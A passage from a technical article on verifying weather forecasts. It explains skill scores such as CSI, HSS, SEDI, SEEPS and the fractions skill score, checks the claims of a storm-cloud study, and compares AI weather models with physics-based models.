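In the flood example, HSS is slightly higher for the smaller set of warnings (0.49 against 0.48), while CSI is higher for the larger set. But this protection weakens as events get rarer. With 10,000 quiet days instead of 700, HSS is 0.54 for the smaller set and 0.56 for the larger one, the same ranking as CSI. When events are rare, so few hits occur by chance that subtracting them makes almost no difference. In Finley's case, CSI was 0.23 and ETS, which subtracts chance hits, was 0.22. For the rarest events, frequency bias is therefore the more useful number to report beside CSI.

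Ebert and Milne prefer the Peirce skill score, POD − *F*, partly because CSI and HSS treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. They compare two forecasters who each have 5 hits and 500 correct negatives. The first has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and the second has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. Both get an HSS of 0.62 and a CSI of 0.45. The Peirce score is 0.82 for the first forecaster and 0.50 for the second, which seems right if the event is an avalanche.

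But the Peirce score encourages even more warnings than CSI does. An extra warning adds *p* divided by the number of events to POD, and (1 − *p*) divided by the number of non-events to *F*, so the warning raises the score whenever *p* is above the base rate. For Finley's tornadoes, that would mean warning at any probability above 1.8% and accepting up to 54 false alarms for each extra hit. Some users might want that, but few would keep heeding such warnings.

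### Scores for the rarest events

As events become rarer, CSI usually sinks towards zero even if the forecasts still contain useful information. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, explain that hits, misses and false alarms all become scarcer as the threshold rises, but hits usually disappear fastest. They propose measuring how fast this happens. Their symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI) is

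SEDI = [ln *F* − ln POD − ln(1 − *F*) + ln(1 − POD)] / [ln *F* + ln POD + ln(1 − *F*) + ln(1 − POD)]

SEDI ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 for random forecasts. Finley's SEDI is 0.75. Because the formula uses only POD and *F*, the forecaster who always catches 55% of events and wrongly warns in 5% of non-events has a SEDI of 0.71 at any base rate.

Ferro and Stephenson tested the idea on 6,266 six-hour rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland, from an older Met Office model. As they raised the rainfall threshold, POD fell towards zero, while SEDI and two related indices levelled off at around two-thirds. Under their mathematical model, a limit of two-thirds means POD falls by a factor of about 1.6 each time the event becomes ten times rarer. The table applies this rate to a hypothetical forecaster who has a frequency bias of 1 and catches half of all events at a base rate of 1%.

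| Base rate | POD | CSI | CSI of random warnings | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.005 | 0.79 |
| 0.1% | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.0005 | 0.74 |
| 0.01% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.00005 | 0.71 |

At a base rate of 0.01%, a CSI of 0.11 is about 2,200 times what random warnings would score. Someone who saw only the CSI column might conclude from the low score that the rarest events are practically unpredictable.

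Ferro and Stephenson advise calculating SEDI only after recalibration, which adjusts the forecast threshold until the numbers of forecast and observed events are equal. Recalibration corrects for any tendency to make storms too weak, so a model that always forecasts gales as 14 m/s winds could have an excellent SEDI and still never trigger a gale warning. Ferro and Stephenson suggest reporting the bias of the original forecasts as well. SEDI is also undefined if any of the four counts is zero, which is common when there are few events. Small samples make any score uncertain. With ten independent events and a POD of 0.5, the standard error of POD is 0.16.

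All these scores also ignore how far a forecast was from the threshold. If the real wind is 30 m/s and the threshold is 17 m/s, forecasts of 5 and 16.9 m/s both count as misses. A forecast of 17.1 m/s counts as a hit, although it is nearly 13 m/s too low. Calculating CSI at several thresholds, such as 17, 25 and 30 m/s, recovers some of this information. A model that makes storms too weak will score well at the lowest threshold and poorly at the higher ones.

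### How SEEPS discourages drizzle

Two categories are often too few for rain. Rodwell, Haiden and Richardson point out in *Developments in precipitation verification* that a single yes-or-no split cannot test a forecast of both whether it will be dry and how much rain will fall. SEEPS (stable equitable error in probability space), the score WeatherBench 2 uses for rainfall, therefore has three categories. Its designers, Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues, described it in 2010 in *A new equitable score suitable for verifying precipitation in numerical weather prediction*.

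WeatherBench 2 counts a day with less than 0.25 mm of rain as dry. It sets the boundary between light and heavy rain for each place and date so that days of light rain are twice as common as days of heavy rain. The penalty for each kind of wrong forecast depends on how often the place is dry. The penalties below are calculated with Rasp and colleagues' formula for an example place where half of all days are dry, a third have light rain and a sixth have heavy rain.

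| Forecast | Observed dry | Observed light | Observed heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Light | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Heavy | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The designers chose the penalties so that a forecaster gains nothing by always giving the same answer. Always forecasting dry weather gives an average penalty of 1/3 × 1.0 + 1/6 × 4.0 = 1. Always forecasting light rain gives 1/2 × 1.0 + 1/6 × 3.0 = 1, and always forecasting heavy rain also gives 1. A perfect forecast has a penalty of 0.

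The table also shows why a blurred forecast scores badly. Suppose a town has a 25% chance of getting 30 mm of rain from a thunderstorm and will otherwise stay dry. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 7.5 mm. If that counts as light rain, its expected penalty is 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 3.0 = 1.5. A dry forecast has an expected penalty of 1.0 and a heavy-rain forecast 1.2, so the light-rain forecast is the worst of the three. At this location, light rain is never the best forecast when the only possibilities are dry weather and a downpour.

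A forecaster choosing between those two possibilities should forecast heavy rain when its probability is above about 29%. Unlike the threshold for CSI, this one depends on the local climate and not on the forecaster's other results. SEEPS leaves out places that are dry on more than 85% or fewer than 10% of days, so it doesn't cover flash floods in deserts.

### WeatherBench 2 with yes-or-no forecasts

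WeatherBench 2's main scorecards don't include any yes-or-no scores. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An extension of WeatherBench 2 to binary hydroclimatic forecasts*, applied seventeen of these scores to WeatherBench 2's forecasts for 2020. Eight of them, including accuracy, CSI, ETS and HSS, depend on the base rate, while the other nine, including POD, the Peirce score and SEDI, don't.

They compared the AI models Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi with HRES, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and with the mean of that ensemble. A "wet extreme" was a 24-hour rainfall above the 90th percentile for the grid cell, and a "warm extreme" was a daily maximum temperature above the 90th percentile. Each kind of extreme occurs about 37 times a year, so most are not disasters, but the researchers also tried thresholds from the 80th to the 99th percentile.

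Their main measure was the ROC skill score, which works for both single and ensemble forecasts. With an ensemble, a user can issue a warning at a probability of 10%, 20% or any other level. Plotting POD against *F* for every possible level gives the relative operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The ROC skill score is twice the area under that curve, minus 1, so random forecasts score 0 and perfect ones score 1. The table gives some of the global results.

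| Forecast | Wet, 3 days ahead | Wet, 10 days ahead | Warm, 3 days ahead | Warm, 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Physics-based ensemble | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| GraphCast | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| FuXi | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Pangu-Weather | – | – | 0.63 | 0.29 |

The ensemble scores far higher than HRES, but part of its lead comes from how the score is calculated. A single yes-or-no forecast gives only one point on the ROC curve, so its ROC skill score reduces to POD − *F*, the Peirce score. The ensemble's score uses the points for all its warning levels. If the forecast signals before events and non-events follow two bell curves of equal width, a ROC skill score of 0.90 corresponds to a Peirce score of about 0.76 at the best single warning level. That is still well above the 0.59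 for HRES, so the ensemble does seem to be better.

For warm extremes, GraphCast and FuXi tended to do better than HRES up to about three days ahead and worse after that. Zhao and colleagues note that the AI models' lead ends sooner here than in comparisons of average error, and HSS and SEDI showed the same thing. They attribute the decline at longer lead times to over-smoothing. Average-type scores can hide it. Ten days ahead, FuXi had a better Brier score than HRES, even though its ROC skill score for wet extremes was only half as high. (The Brier score is the mean squared error of a probability forecast.)

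The results for rain are less reliable, because the researchers used ERA5 rainfall as the truth. A version of GraphCast that starts from ECMWF's operational analysis scored higher than HRES (0.65 against 0.59 three days ahead). In two of the grid cells that the researchers examined closely, GraphCast predicted more of the wet extremes but also gave more false alarms. With a base rate of 10%, one extra hit raises the Peirce score as much as nine extra false alarms lower it, so a model can score higher simply by forecasting more rain.

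Percentile thresholds also caused problems in the desert, where so little rain falls that a trace of false drizzle can count as a wet extreme. At one location in northern Africa, the ROC skill score for forecasts three days ahead was 0.48 for HRES, but −0.94 for GraphCast and −1.00 for FuXi. Both AI models overestimated light rain and underestimated heavier rain.

The threshold mattered as much as the lead time. For warm extremes five days ahead, GraphCast was level with HRES at the 80th percentile (0.70 against 0.69) but well behind at the 99th (0.29 against 0.41). The ensemble's score fell only from 0.93 to 0.83. SEDI for GraphCast's rain forecasts fell from 0.74 to 0.56 over the same range of thresholds, so even a score that doesn't depend on the base rate can fall when events become harder to predict. Another of the seventeen measures, the odds ratio skill score, rose from 0.87 to 0.95,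 which would suggest that rarer events are easier to predict. Zhao and colleagues advise against using it for extremes. The 99th percentile leaves only about four days per grid cell in 2020, many of them probably from the same few heatwaves, so the size of GraphCast's deficit at that threshold is uncertain.

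## Checking a published claim: storm clouds over the Bay of Bengal

In the 2025 study of storm clouds that introduced the term "statistical similarity trap", Munim argues that correlation and SSIM can hide a complete failure to detect dangerous storms, and that CSI reveals it. The study's appendix has enough detail to check both claims.

### The task and the model

Munim wanted to estimate fine-scale storm clouds over Bangladesh and the northern Bay of Bengal from coarse weather data. The inputs are ERA5 temperature, humidity, vertical wind and moisture transport on a grid of about 25 km. The target is an image of cloud-top temperature from Japan's Himawari satellites, with pixels 2 km wide. Munim counts cloud tops at 220 K or colder as dangerous.

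The data set has 1,500 scenes from 2015 to 2023, all from times when a catalogue listed an atmospheric river in the region. Munim used the earliest 1,200 for training, the next 150 for validation and the last 150 for testing. The ERA5 inputs describe the same moment as the image, so the scores measure how well a model converts one kind of map into another. In a real forecast, the inputs would come from a weather model and add their own errors.

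Munim's model, DART, splits this task between two parts of one network. One part learns the scene with every temperature below 225 K raised to 225 K. The other learns how far the coldest clouds fall below 225 K, and the final map is the sum of the two. Training uses scenes with a lot of dangerous cloud more often than other scenes. In the version that produced the headline result, the second part's training also weights errors in the coldest clouds 10 or 25 times as heavily as other errors.

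### A baseline with a 94-degree error

A simple baseline in the study, a separate linear regression for each pixel, produced maps with an average correlation of 0.979 with the satellite images and an SSIM of 0.968, but a CSI of 0.000 at 220 K. Munim presents this as proof that correlation and SSIM mislead, and attributes the zero CSI to over-smoothing.

The appendix also gives the baseline's RMSE as 94 K, which is nearly as large as the whole range of warning thresholds Munim tested for DART, 180 to 280 K. Most of the dangerous clouds must have come out too warm, because maps that were far too cold would have put every pixel below 220 K and scored some hits. A cloud top at 215 K that came out 94 K too warm would appear on the map as 309 K, or 36°C.

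The baseline's R² was −16. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the observed map, so a forecast of the map's average temperature everywhere would score 0. The baseline's squared error was on average about 17 times that forecast's, although a few scenes with little temperature variation may account for much of the difference.

The failure was therefore clear from the squared error. Correlation is unaffected by errors in level, and SSIM barely changes with them. The example is good evidence against using those two scores alone, but it doesn't show that RMSE fails to detect blur.

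It probably doesn't involve much blur either. The correlation is 0.979, so suitably shifting and rescaling each map would leave only about 4% of the variance unexplained (1 − 0.979²). A processing fault is more likely. Another baseline, a random forest, had an SSIM of 0.920 and an RMSE of 366 K. It predicts by averaging temperatures from its training data, so its predictions can't fall outside their range, and no two cloud tops differ by anything like 366 K. Wrong units or a scaling mistake could cause an error that large, but smoothing could not.

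The SSIM values are also suspicious. If the true map is around 225 K and the predicted map is uniformly 94 K too warm, SSIM's brightness factor is about 0.94, which is lower than the 0.968 Munim reports for the whole score. The code may have rescaled the maps before calculating SSIM.

### Four networks compared with always saying yes

The appendix has better evidence that RMSE and CSI can disagree. Munim trained four image networks in the same way and scored them on the test scenes. The last row of the table, which is not from the study, gives the CSI of predicting "yes" at every pixel. This equals the base rate among the test pixels.

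| Forecast | RMSE (K) | CSI at 230 K | CSI at 220 K | CSI at 210 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention U-Net | 15.0 | 0.456 | 0.198 | 0.063 |
| ResNet U-Net | 11.2 | 0.429 | 0.154 | 0.003 |
| Lightweight CNN | 8.6 | 0.404 | 0.135 | 0.004 |
| Original U-Net | 8.8 | 0.427 | 0.122 | 0.011 |
| "Yes" everywhere | – | 0.492 | 0.196 | 0.063 |

The Attention U-Net has the worst RMSE but the best CSI at every threshold. This could be because it placed cold clouds more sharply or because its maps were too cold. The study doesn't report the frequency bias of these four networks, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

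None of the four networks clearly beats forecasting "yes" everywhere. At 230 K they all score lower, and at the other two thresholds the best network only matches it. Munim describes a CSI of about 0.20 at 220 K as a performance ceiling for conventional training, but that is also the base rate. The networks may still have had some skill, but the study doesn't give their HSS, which would help show whether they did.

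The scores at 220 K also vary widely between scenes. The Attention U-Net's standard deviation is 0.201, as large as its average. If the 150 scenes were independent, the standard error of the average would be 0.201/√150 = 0.016. But the six-hourly images are correlated in time, which makes the effective sample smaller, as Munim, Saiem and colleagues (2026) note in *A Free Knob*, a follow-up that uses the same 1,500 scenes.

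Differences between training runs may be a bigger problem. In a separate experiment on input choice, Munim again trained an Attention U-Net on all five inputs, with the same loss and training schedule. This time its CSI at 220 K was 0.043 instead of 0.198, and its RMSE was 8.7 K instead of 15.0 K. The gap between these two runs is twice the gap between the best and worst networks in the table.

This also weakens one of the study's main findings, that leaving out moisture transport raises the score for detecting dangerous cloud by 270%, from 0.043 to 0.161. The other run that included moisture transport scored 0.198, so the 0.043 may have come from a poor run. The follow-up shows how much chance can affect scores, though in a different task. Munim and colleagues trained a crowd-counting network five times, changing only the random seed, and its CSI ranged from 0.002 to 0.319.

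### DART's headline score

Munim's main comparison used only the 111 test scenes in which dangerous cloud covered at least 1% of the area. DART had a CSI of 0.273, and an Attention U-Net trained with similar extra weight on cold clouds had 0.270.

Removing the scenes with little dangerous cloud raises the base rate. According to Munim and colleagues, dangerous cloud covers 20.27% of the scored area over all 150 test scenes, so the percentages for the individual scenes sum to 150 × 20.27 ≈ 3,040. The 39 excluded scenes have less than 1% each, so they contribute less than 39 to that sum. The remaining 111 scenes must therefore average between 27.0% and 27.4%. Forecasting dangerous cloud everywhere in those scenes would give a CSI of about 0.27, the same as both networks.

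This calculation is not in either paper. It assumes that Munim measured coverage and CSI on the same part of the image. Over the full image, coverage is 19.62%, and forecasting "yes" everywhere would score about 0.26. DART's lead would still be only about 0.01.

The other scores do distinguish between the forecasts. The table adds two of the other seven versions of DART that Munim tested. The last row is again calculated.

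| Forecast | CSI | HSS | POD | Average frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART, headline version | 0.273 | 0.148 | 0.57 | 2.5 |
| DART, version with the highest CSI | 0.277 | 0.140 | 0.66 | 3.3 |
| DART, no extra weight on cold clouds | 0.243 | 0.169 | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| Attention U-Net | 0.270 | 0.047 | 0.90 | 6.7 |
| "Yes" everywhere | 0.27 | 0 | 1 | at least 3.7 |

HSS is 0 for a forecast of "yes" everywhere, 0.047 for the Attention U-Net and 0.148 for DART. With 111 independent scenes, the difference between the two networks would be about five standard errors, so it would probably still be convincing with a much smaller effective sample. DART locates cold clouds better than the Attention U-Net as Munim ran it, although 0.148 is a modest score.

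Choosing among the eight versions of DART by CSI alone would mean picking the one with the lowest HSS and the most over-warning. Another version has the same CSI as the headline version (0.273) but a higher HSS (0.176) and slightly less over-warning.

The frequency biases are averages of each scene's ratio of predicted to actual dangerous cloud, so they can be much higher than the overall ratio. Dangerous cloud covers about 27% of the area, so even forecasting it everywhere would predict only 1/0.27 = 3.7 times as much as there was. The Attention U-Net's average of 6.7 therefore cannot be its overall bias. The average is that high because scenes with little dangerous cloud produce very large ratios. If a model predicts 30% coverage where the truth is 1%, that scene has a frequency bias of 30. If it correctly predicts 60% in the next scene, the average bias is 15.5, but the two scenes together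 have a bias of 90/61, or about 1.5.

Munim also notes that DART's CSI is higher than the 0.19 to 0.22 that leading high-resolution physics-based models achieved in a 2017 American evaluation. The comparison is weak evidence of which is better, because CSI depends on the base rate and DART's inputs came from a reanalysis of the same moment.

### The Chittagong flood

Munim then tested DART on the floods around Chittagong in August 2023, which affected 2.4 million people. At noon UTC on 7 August, DART had a CSI of 0.823, a POD of 0.960 and a false alarm ratio of 0.148. Munim cites the case as evidence that DART is ready for use in real disasters.

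Dangerous cloud covered 83.0% of the scene, so a forecast of "yes" everywhere would have scored 0.830, slightly more than DART's 0.823. DART's performance in the other 17% can be calculated from its published scores. Its hits covered 0.960 × 83.0 = 79.7% of the scene. Its false alarm ratio was 0.148, so false alarms covered another 13.8%. DART therefore marked about four-fifths of the safe area as dangerous. Its HSS is 0.19, which is better than chance but much less impressive than 0.823.

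The result for a smaller storm in September 2023 is more convincing, even though its CSI was only 0.528. Dangerous cloud covered 9.6% of that scene, so answering "yes" everywhere would have given a CSI of 0.096, and DART's HSS works out at about 0.65. But Munim chose this scene because it had the highest CSI of those with 1–10% coverage, so it doesn't show how well DART usually performs.

### Better placement or just more warnings?

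Even the difference in HSS doesn't show that DART's two-part design is better. The Attention U-Net predicted far too much dangerous cloud, so making all its maps a few degrees warmer might have improved its HSS without any change to the network.

To test this, Munim and colleagues propose adjusting each model's values so that their overall distribution matches the observations in a separate set of cases, and then scoring the models again. The adjustment doesn't change how the pixels rank from coldest to warmest. If it removes most of one model's lead, the original scores are not good evidence that this model places storms better.

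They applied the test to CasCast, a rain nowcasting system that adds a diffusion model to a simpler network. They measured CSI at the highest intensity threshold of SEVIR, the American storm collection, counting a block of 16 by 16 pixels as a "yes" if any pixel in it reached the threshold. The simpler network had a CSI of 0.147 and a frequency bias of 0.17, because its peaks were too weak. Adding the diffusion model raised the CSI to 0.307 and the frequency bias to 1.04. After they made the same kind of adjustment to both, the CSIs were 0.264 and 0.298, so the diffusion model's advantage fell from 109% to 13%. When they made the adjustment after grouping the pixels into blocks, the full system scored slightly lower than the simpler network.

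Getting the intensity right is valuable in itself, as Munim and colleagues acknowledge. A forecaster who needs warnings at a fixed threshold should score the values the model will actually deliver. The adjusted comparison instead tests whether a new design is better at locating storms. Munim and colleagues recommend reporting the frequency bias beside the original score, and repeating the comparison after adjustment when the models' biases differ.

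### Checks to make on any table of scores

1. Add a row for "yes" everywhere. Calculate it for the cases that the researchers scored, where the event may be much more common than in the full data set.

2. Look for an error in physical units beside any correlation or SSIM, and ask whether an error of that size is plausible.

3. Read CSI together with frequency bias and HSS. If the models' frequency biases differ widely, compare them again after adjusting each one on separate data.

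4. Find out whether the researchers averaged the scores over cases or pooled all the counts first. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group linked to the World Meteorological Organization, advises care when combining scores that are ratios. Pooling can also mislead. Hamill and Juras, in *Measuring forecast skill*, warn that many common scores can misstate skill when the event is more frequent in some cases than in others. Suppose dangerous cloud covers 80% of one scene and 4% of another, and a model says "yes" everywhere in the first and "no" everywhere in the second. The pooled HSS is 0.76, although the model has no idea where the cloud is within either scene.

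5. Look for error bounds, which the working group considers especially important for rare events. They should reflect the number of separate storms, not the number of pixels or images. For a claim about a network's design, also look for results from several training runs.

6. Check how the researchers chose their example cases, and whether the model's inputs would have been available when a forecaster needed them.

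## Giving credit for near misses

A sharp forecast that puts a one-cell storm in the next cell gets a CSI of 0, the same as a forecast of no storm. The error counts as both a miss and a false alarm, which is the double penalty again. A small shift lowers CSI more when the storm is small. If rain above 10 mm covers an area ten cells wide, moving it one cell sideways gives a CSI of 9/11 = 0.82. If the core above 50 mm is only two cells wide, the same shift gives 1/3 = 0.33. Small position errors therefore cause part of the usual fall in CSI at high thresholds. *Extreme Weather Nowcasting via Local Precipitation Pattern Prediction* (2026) warns that CSI penalises sharp forecasts for this reason and overrates blurred ones.

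Evaluators can relax the requirement for an exact match in two main ways, by comparing neighbourhoods instead of single cells or by matching whole storms.

### The fractions skill score

The fractions skill score (FSS), which Nigel Roberts and Humphrey Lean introduced in 2008, compares how much of a neighbourhood the event covers in the forecast and in the observations. For each cell, let *F* be the share of cells in a surrounding window where the forecast exceeds the threshold, and *O* the same share for the observations. Then, summing over all cells,

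FSS = 1 − Σ(*F* − *O*)² / Σ(*F*² + *O*²)

A perfect forecast scores 1. Take a long row of cells with a storm in cell 5 and a forecast storm in cell 6. With a window of one cell, *F* and *O* differ by 1 in both cells, so the score is 1 − 2/2 = 0. With a window of three cells, *O* is 1/3 in cells 4, 5 and 6, and *F* is 1/3 in cells 5, 6 and 7. They now differ only in cells 4 and 7, and the score is

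1 − (2 × 1/9) / (6 × 1/9) = 0.67

A forecast of no storm still scores 0 at any window width. For a narrow storm displaced by *d* cells, the score is 1 − *d*/*w* if the window width *w* is at least *d*. *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (Antonio and Aitchison, 2023) gives this formula for idealised rain bands.

With a one-cell window, the FSS equals F1 and ranks forecasts in the same order as CSI. A wider window can change the ranking, as it does for the storm that was equally likely to strike any of three cells. The scores below assume calm cells on either side and a gale threshold of 17 m/s.

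| Forecast (m/s) | FSS, one-cell window | FSS, three-cell window |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 6, 6 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 14, 14, 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 18, 18, 18 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

CSI ranked the blanket gale warning first. The three-cell FSS scores the sharp guess higher, because that guess misplaces gales by at most two cells and predicts the right number of them.

### Choosing the window and judging the score

The window should match how far a forecast can misplace a storm and still be useful. That distance might be 10 km for a city's drains and 100 km for a regional power company. The window's size should be given in kilometres rather than grid cells, because three cells span 3 km on a 1 km radar grid but about 80 km on a quarter-degree grid.

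Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments*, instead tried windows up to 11 grid points wide and chose the three-point window, where the models beat a random forecast by the most. But a user may care about a different scale. Reporting scores for several windows avoids this problem.

Many papers call a forecast useful once its FSS exceeds (1 + *b*)/2, where *b* is the base rate. For a rare event this threshold is about 0.5, which the forecast of a narrow storm reaches when the window is twice as wide as the distance between the forecast and observed storms. The threshold therefore works reasonably well for estimating how far a forecast misplaces a storm. But Antonio and Aitchison show that it is a poor test of skill, because its derivation uses one kind of forecast in the numerator and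 another in the denominator, and applies only to single grid cells.

They suggest comparing the FSS with the score of a forecast that places the same number of events at random. If *s*² is the variance of the observed fractions, that score is

2*b*² / [2*b*² + *b*(1 − *b*)/*w*² + *s*²]

For a single cell this is *b*. It rises as the window widens, because the forecast and observed fractions both approach the base rate everywhere. With a base rate of 10%, a window 21 cells wide and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the observed fractions, random placement scores 0.66. The usual threshold for a useful forecast is 0.55, so a forecast with no information would pass.

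Antonio and Aitchison found real cases of this among ECMWF's physics-based rain forecasts for East Africa, using satellite estimates as the truth. For the evening of 15 March 2019, the FSS reached the usual mark with a window about 2,000 km wide. At that scale, the forecast tended to put the most rain where the least fell. It beat random placement only with windows narrower than about 200 km. The forecast for 1 March had the opposite problem, beating random placement at every scale but not reaching the usual mark until the window was about 100 km wide.

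### Extra storms can raise the score

The FSS can also reward over-forecasting. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a storm will strike one of ten cells in a row, all equally likely. With a three-cell window, forecasting one storm in cell 5 gives an expected FSS of 0.30. Forecasting three separate storms, in cells 2, 5 and 8, raises it to 0.43, because nearly every possible storm is now close to a forecast one. The score rises even though the forecaster has no new information and predicts three times too many storms. Forecasting a storm in all ten cells would score only 0.19, so the gain depends on spacing out a few storms.

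This agrees with more general results. Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, shows mathematically that the FSS is often higher for forecasts with too many events, especially when they match the observed pattern poorly. *A Generative Deep Learning Approach to Stochastic Downscaling of Precipitation Forecasts* (2022) reports that small-scale noise can inflate the score at intermediate window sizes. The model's developers also calculated an ensemble version of the score from the share of members above the threshold in each cell, and this version did not seem to have the same flaw.

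Antonio recommends percentile thresholds, which give the forecast and the observations the same number of events. The forecaster in the example could then name only one cell. As with CSI, percentile thresholds hide the error when forecast storms are always too weak, so evaluators still need the frequency bias at the original threshold. Smoothing a forecast can still raise its FSS slightly. Antonio finds that smoothing can add only about 0.01 to the FSS when the forecast and observed fractions have a correlation of 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for a related score based more directly on squared error.

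These incentives matter more once developers train on the score. Apple's rain model FitzRoy first learns to generate realistic rain maps. In a second training stage, it generates several maps for the same hour, and training adjusts the network by rewarding the better ones. Sener, Avati and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion*, built that reward from the FSS over 25 km and the frequency bias, at four thresholds from 0.25 to 16 mm. Including the frequency bias discourages the scattering trick, and the finished model overpredicts heavy rain only slightly. But they also tested FitzRoy on the 25 km FSS, so a lead on that score is weaker evidence than FitzRoy's close match to the power spectrum of radar rainfall, which was not part of the reward.

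### CSI over neighbourhoods

Nowcasting papers more often keep CSI and widen what counts as a hit. *FlowCast* (2025) uses the same 16-by-16-pixel blocks as the CasCast test, so a forecast storm anywhere in a block matches an observed storm anywhere in the same block. The score then depends on where the block edges fall. A storm forecast 15 pixels from its observed position can count as a hit, while one forecast a single pixel away but across a block edge counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

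*MW-Nowcast* (2026) avoids fixed edges by giving every cell in both maps the maximum of the 5 by 5 square centered on it. It then counts hits, misses and false alarms as usual. A one-cell storm becomes a square of 25 cells. If the forecast is off by one cell horizontally, the two squares share 20 cells and the CSI is 20/(20 + 5 + 5) = 0.67 instead of 0.

Taking the maximum makes it easy to raise the score by over-forecasting, because one pixel of heavy rain counts as much as a whole block of it. Suppose heavy rain covers 1% of the pixels but touches 20% of the 16 by 16 blocks. A forecaster who puts one pixel of heavy rain in every block gets a pooled CSI of 0.20 without knowing anything about the weather. The frequency bias reveals this over-forecasting if it is calculated on the blocks, where it is 5. The ordinary bias, calculated on pixels, is 0.4 and suggests too little heavy rain, because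 the forecast puts heavy rain on only 1/256 of the map, or 0.4%.

Both the frequency bias and the score for forecasting "yes" everywhere therefore need recalculating after pooling. This may also be why the diffusion model in CasCast lost its lead when Munim and colleagues adjusted the forecasts after pooling them. A large gain in CSI from pooling can come from slightly misplaced storms, but also from speckle.

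### Matching whole storms

Object-based methods compare storms much as a forecaster would when looking at two maps. The most widely used is MODE, the Method for Object-based Diagnostic Evaluation. It marks the cells above a threshold and treats each connected patch as an object. It then rates how well each pair of forecast and observed objects agrees in position, area, orientation and other properties. Each rating runs from 0 to 1, and MODE combines them into a "total interest". Pairs with a total interest above a cutoff, usually 0.7, count as matches. An unmatched observed storm is a miss and an unmatched forecast storm is a false alarm, so POD and CSI can be calculated for storms instead of cells.

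*HRRRCast* (2025) used this method to test an AI imitation of HRRR, the American weather agency's physics-based model with a 3 km grid. The AI ensemble had a higher POD and CSI than HRRR for areas of radar echo above 20 dBZ, a threshold that includes fairly light rain. This preliminary test compared ten AI forecasts with a single HRRR forecast.

The separate properties are often more informative than the count of matches because they show whether a forecast storm was too small, too weak or too far north, but they describe only the storms that matched. Luo and colleagues compared Pangu-Weather, FuXi and two versions of FengWu on the conditions around ten strong tornadoes in Oklahoma, with ERA5 as the truth. One of their measures combined instability, moisture and wind changes with height into an index of tornado risk. The average displacement of matched high-risk areas rose only from 75 to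 90 km as lead time increased, but that average left out most of the worst forecasts because they had no match. One day ahead, the models had a match in seven to ten of the events, and seven days ahead in only two to five.

The matching rules are also somewhat arbitrary. A pair with a total interest of 0.71 is a hit, while one with 0.69 is a miss and a false alarm. Luo and colleagues note that their counts depend on both this cutoff and the threshold that defines the objects. They set that threshold at the 75th percentile, which marked a quarter of the region as high. Overprediction can also help a model score matches, and they suggest that the models matched more areas of high storm energy partly because the forecast areas were too large and joined up. An evaluator should repeat the matching with a few other cutoffs and check whether the models' ranking changes.

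Atmospheric rivers suit this approach because their landfall matters more than their exact outline. *Physics-Based Versus AI Weather Prediction Models* (Davis, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) examined 152 daily forecasts for the US West Coast. HRES detected the rivers better than the AI models for the first four days, although the AI models often had lower RMSEs. Aurora was the worst at detecting them despite its low RMSE. In Extreme Weather Bench, McGovern and colleagues found that AI models placed the centre of the landfalling river better than HRES in North America, but not in Europe or Australia, where there were fewer cases.

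### Cyclone tracks and intensity

Matching is simpler for tropical cyclones because each storm has a name and a best track. A tracking program finds the storm's centre in the forecast at each time step. The track error is the distance between the forecast and observed centres at the same time, and the intensity error is the difference in peak wind or lowest pressure. The two errors need to be reported separately, as the AI forecasts of Hurricane Laura showed.

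Different mistakes can produce the same distance error. If a storm moves at 20 km/h, a forecast that is off by 100 km along the storm's path has it reaching the right town five hours early or late, while a forecast that is off by 100 km across the path has it hitting another town. McGovern and colleagues therefore score the place and time of landfall separately. They estimate both by drawing a straight line between the storm's last position at sea and its first on land. The AI models had mixed results against HRES on the place of landfall.

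As with object matching, a forecast storm so weak that the program loses it stops counting toward the average error. A fair comparison uses only the storms and times that the program could follow in every model's forecast, and also reports how many it lost in each.

### GraphCast against a 3 km model

How much credit a score gives for near misses can decide whether an AI model or a high-resolution physics-based model appears better. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) compared HRRR with a version of GraphCast that starts from the American GFS analysis. It used 973 forecasts, one from each midnight UTC between January 2022 and August 2024, and scored six-hour rainfall up to 48 hours ahead. It checked the forecasts against rain gauges at weather stations across the contiguous United States, which avoids the problems with ERA5 rainfall data.

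Their method treats all the forecast values around a station as equally likely outcomes and scores them with CRPS. Suppose 40 mm falls at a station where HRRR predicted none, but a third of the surrounding HRRR cells have 40 mm and the rest are dry. The forecast at the station alone is off by 40 mm. The neighbourhood gives a one-in-three chance of 40 mm, so its CRPS is (2/3)² × 40 = 17.8 mm. If the station stays dry, the neighbourhood scores (1/3)² × 40 = 4.4 mm, so the method still penalises false alarms.

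GraphCast's grid cells are far larger than HRRR's, so Loveday and Hertneky compared the models using neighbourhoods of about the same area. To score extremes, they used a version of CRPS that counts only rainfall amounts above the local 99th percentile.

| Grid values used | Approximate area | All rain | Extreme rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from each model | 3 × 3 km for HRRR, 21 × 27 km for GraphCast | HRRR better for 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast better at all lead times |
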